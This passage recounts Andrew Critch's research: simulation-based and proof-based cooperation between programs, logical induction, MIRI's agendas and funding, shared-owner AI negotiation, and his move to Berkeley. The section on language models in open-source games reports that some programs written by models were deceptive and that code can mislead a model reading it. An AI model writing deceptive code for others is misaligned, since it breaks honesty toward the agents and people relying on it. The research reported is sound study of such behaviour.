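The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 levels long on average. The program that ends the chain cooperates, and every level above copies that move.

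This program is slightly less safe, because DefectBot exploits it with probability ε and gets 1 + 2ε points on average. When ε is 1%, that average is 1.02, well below the 2 points for cooperating, so the programs still form an equilibrium.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that his simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If a proof exists that the simulator cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates whether it ends the chain of simulations or copies FairBot's move. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

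With three players, simulation may never finish if ε is small, because each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the calls multiply faster than they end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the programs share a source of random numbers, so that all the simulations can stop at the same depth. Depth then works much like the rounds of a repeated game, and the programs can sustain a much wider range of outcomes.

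Oesterheld considers simulation less computationally demanding than searching for proofs. Critch disagrees, and argued in his essay *Acausal normalcy* that agents can write out a self-validating argument about each other without the endless nesting that occurs in simulations. He cited both his 2019 paper and Payor's lemma. Each has a point, because checking a known proof is quick but finding one may be hopeless, while a simulator can start work on any opponent it can run.

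### Language models as players

Language models can write programs and read other people's, so they can play open-source games in practice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether leading models could predict and classify what a program would do. They then had models submit programs against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations, and revise them over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

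Without a proof, a model that reads its opponent's code can only make an informed guess about what the opponent will do, and the deceptive programs show that code can be written to mislead it. FairBot is unexploitable only because it requires a proof that its opponent will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. An appendix explains cooperation between FairBots using the ordinary version of Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. Neither experiment depends on Critch's bounded theorem.

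## Critch's other work at MIRI and his move to Berkeley, 2016 to 2018

Critch worked out the bounded Löb theorem on his own. In 2016 he also worked on two joint projects at MIRI, and one of them, logical induction, later helped MIRI win a large grant. By January 2017 he had begun studying how a single AI should serve owners who disagree, and the next month he started a job at UC Berkeley.

### Logical induction

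Logical induction deals with logical uncertainty, one of the six problems in the agent foundations programme. For example, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, though a computer could work it out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explained in *Logical Induction* why ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In standard logic, a true statement is implied by every statement, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

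Their alternative treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 30% must buy or sell its shares at 30 cents. A slow process proves theorems one by one. The logical induction criterion is roughly that no trader whose trades for each day can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

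If the reasoner prices a sentence at 40 cents and its negation at 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure that one of them is worth $1, without knowing what the sentence means. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually stop. For the same reason, it must learn statistical patterns. If it kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, a trader could buy every such share, and about one in ten would pay $1. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits.

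Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many good properties follow from it. One concerns self-reference, which had caused much of the difficulty in Critch's own work. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. The algorithm only allows trades that change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists. Reasoners that meet the criterion, called logical inductors, learn accurate beliefs about their own beliefs and learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from trusting its own proofs in a comparably general way.

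The algorithm is far too slow to use, and there is no computable bound on how long its beliefs take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use." They hoped the idea would later guide practical methods, as Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable 1964 ideal of prediction had done in machine learning.

Critch was the third of five authors. The others were Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jessica Taylor and Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director. The five did not record who contributed what, but Critch later wrote of "Garrabrant's logical inductors," which suggests he gave Garrabrant most of the credit. Critch helped present the work, and his *Resume* (2016), which he kept updating into 2017, lists a lecture on logical induction at MIT in December 2016. The same five also wrote a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem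 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

Logical induction also changed how MIRI approached the problems that Critch had worked on with Löb's theorem. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's work on decision theory now used probability in places where it had once used provability. MIRI made the change because most of its recent progress on Vingean reflection, the problem of reasoning about smarter agents, had come from the newer methods.

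### The machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, for AI systems developed from the machine learning of the time. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch set it out that year in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Its research problems included how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, and how to stop a system from causing large side effects while it pursues its goal.

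According to a reply in the discussion of Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016), the agenda's premise was that powerful AI might arrive soon, leaving little time for alignment research, and might be no better understood than deep learning was then. Agent foundations had started from idealised agents instead.

Critch seems to have had a small part in the agenda. In the same discussion, Soares called it "Jessica's agenda," and Critch left the paper out of the selected publications in his *Resume*, where he listed three papers on logical induction. The agenda also started slowly. MIRI classed most of this research as error tolerance or value specification. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), Soares rated MIRI's 2016 results 1 for error tolerance and 2 for value specification. He rated the area that included logical induction 5.

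### Open Philanthropy's review

In September 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, published a review of MIRI's research. MIRI had submitted five recent results that it considered especially good, all on agent foundations. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four results, as did seven professors and a graduate student from outside the organisation. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

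Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem provers that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

Open Philanthropy also doubted that agent foundations would do much to reduce the risks from AI, compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, so this objection matters more now than it did then. But Open Philanthropy said its judgement of the agenda's potential was tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most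 optimistic.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had publicised the alignment problem when few others were paying attention. Open Philanthropy had not thoroughly reviewed the machine learning agenda, on which MIRI had done very little work by then.

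In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that two of the papers, which dealt with different halves of the problem of logical uncertainty, were not very compelling on their own. They mattered to MIRI because the obvious methods for the two halves were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. Before the reviews, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he saw only a 20% chance of outside reviewers rating the first paper "good," and an 8% chance for the second.

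Soares thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He expected it to be very hard. He was also more hopeful than Open Philanthropy's advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. A funder who agrees with him on both points might support agent foundations even if the early papers are modest, while one who disagrees on both has little reason to, however good the mathematics is.

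He thought MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches," and gave Critch's theorem as one example. He wrote that Löb's theorem is an odd tool for game theory, but that Critch had used it to prove his cooperation result.

Even so, Critch's paper was not among the five that MIRI sent. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a critic asked why MIRI had not submitted the papers that academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have sent the bounded Löb paper and another on agents that learn to predict each other. He attributed the choice to an honest miscommunication about the purpose of the reviews. Open Philanthropy's low opinion of the mathematics therefore doesn't extend to Critch's theorem, though its doubts about the agenda's usefulness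 still apply.

The critic had also bet $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more highly, and he lost. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below what it had withheld in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that an outstanding machine learning researcher had given logical induction "a very positive review." This was one person's opinion of one result, but it was the result that outside academics had not been able to review in 2016. Critch's joint work thus did more for MIRI's standing with this funder than his solo theorem did.

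### One AI for two owners

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what two parties should agree on if they build an AI together. The parties might be a couple buying a household robot or two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If they can't agree, each may build its own, and countries could end up in an arms race that leaves less time for safety. Critch wanted to make sharing easier to negotiate.

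He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. A policy is a complete plan for how the AI will respond to anything it might observe. Critch showed that the obvious approach, giving each party's goals a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum, fails when the parties have different beliefs. That approach is based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

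Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. If it rains, the AI multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. If it stays dry, the ratio is 9 to 1 in Bob's favour. If they make the same forecasts for a second day and it rains both days, the ratio reaches 81 to 1 in Alice's favour.

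In general, the AI should choose its next action to maximise

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight. P₁ is the probability, under her beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given its actions. E₁ is how well she would expect the action to serve her goals, given those observations. The second half is the same for Bob. If the two have identical beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights never shift, and Harsanyi's rule is correct.

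In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With equal fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. If they instead agree to give Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this agreement, and every policy that uses fixed weights is worse for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate.

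The proof takes three steps:

1. The AI can choose at random between policies at the start, so it can achieve any average of two achievable outcomes. By a standard fact about convex shapes, every Pareto optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expectations, each calculated from that person's own beliefs.
2. The same sum is the expected score in an imaginary problem with only one owner. A hidden, weighted coin decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her goals count, or the world works as Bob believes and his goals count.
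3. The best policy for this imaginary problem uses what it observes to update its estimate of how the coin landed. By Bayes's rule, each observation raises the odds for whichever person thought it more likely. Those odds are the shifting weights.

The AI is in effect settling a bet between its owners, and each accepts the terms because each expects to win. The AI uses what it learns to estimate how an action would serve each person, but it also reduces the influence of those whose forecasts prove wrong. Someone whose forecasts are bad enough can lose almost all influence, which is a serious drawback for anyone who doubts their own judgement.

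The result therefore depends on Alice and Bob knowing each other's beliefs, knowing that they both know them, and still seeing no reason to change their minds. Critch called this assumption critical. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should revise her forecast before betting on it.

Critch also noted that Pareto optimality alone does not make a deal fair, since a policy that serves only Alice can qualify, and that either party might lie about its beliefs or exaggerate how well it could do without a deal. He added that the model separates the AI from its environment, which is unrealistic if others can copy or simulate it, and cited his 2016 paper because copies of an AI might cooperate with each other in strange ways. He acknowledged that the theorem needed only basic mathematics and took this as a sign that there were more easy results to find in the subject.

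Later in 2017, in *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Stuart Russell presented the same result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem. Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016.

### The move to Berkeley

When MIRI (2017) announced the negotiation paper on 25 January 2017, it described Critch as a MIRI research fellow. His *Resume* says he started as a research scientist at CHAI in February 2017. It also lists the MIRI fellowship as continuing, with 40 hours a week for each job. He probably did not work 80 hours a week, because MIRI later said he had been on leave.

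In a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted in March 2017, MIRI wrote that Critch had begun a "two-year stint" at CHAI to help launch its research programme. MIRI still called him one of its research fellows. A May version of the negotiation paper lists both affiliations, while the paper with Russell lists only Berkeley.

In March 2018, before the two years were up, MIRI announced that Critch, "previously on leave from MIRI," had accepted a permanent position as CHAI's first research scientist. During his leave he had also helped launch the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit he founded to take on operational work for research groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

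Critch says his MIRI fellowship ran from 2015 to 2017 and his work at CHAI began in 2017. Those dates reflect where he was mainly working. MIRI's announcements suggest that he remained formally affiliated with MIRI until early 2018.

MIRI said only that the move was to help set up CHAI and, later, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In 2018 it congratulated Critch and said he would keep working with its team and advising it. The move also suited his research. His negotiation paper ended with an appeal for collaborators, and one of the gaps it listed was how an AI could learn what its owners want. For this he suggested building on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Russell and his Berkeley colleagues. His *Resume* now listed "Shared ownership protocols for AI systems" first among his research interests.

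In November 2020 Critch compared agent foundations with nine other fields in a post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored agent foundations low for helping to prevent AI from causing human extinction but high for educational value, and he still considered it neglected. He expected more direct help from fields such as computational social choice, which studies how groups with different preferences can make decisions together.
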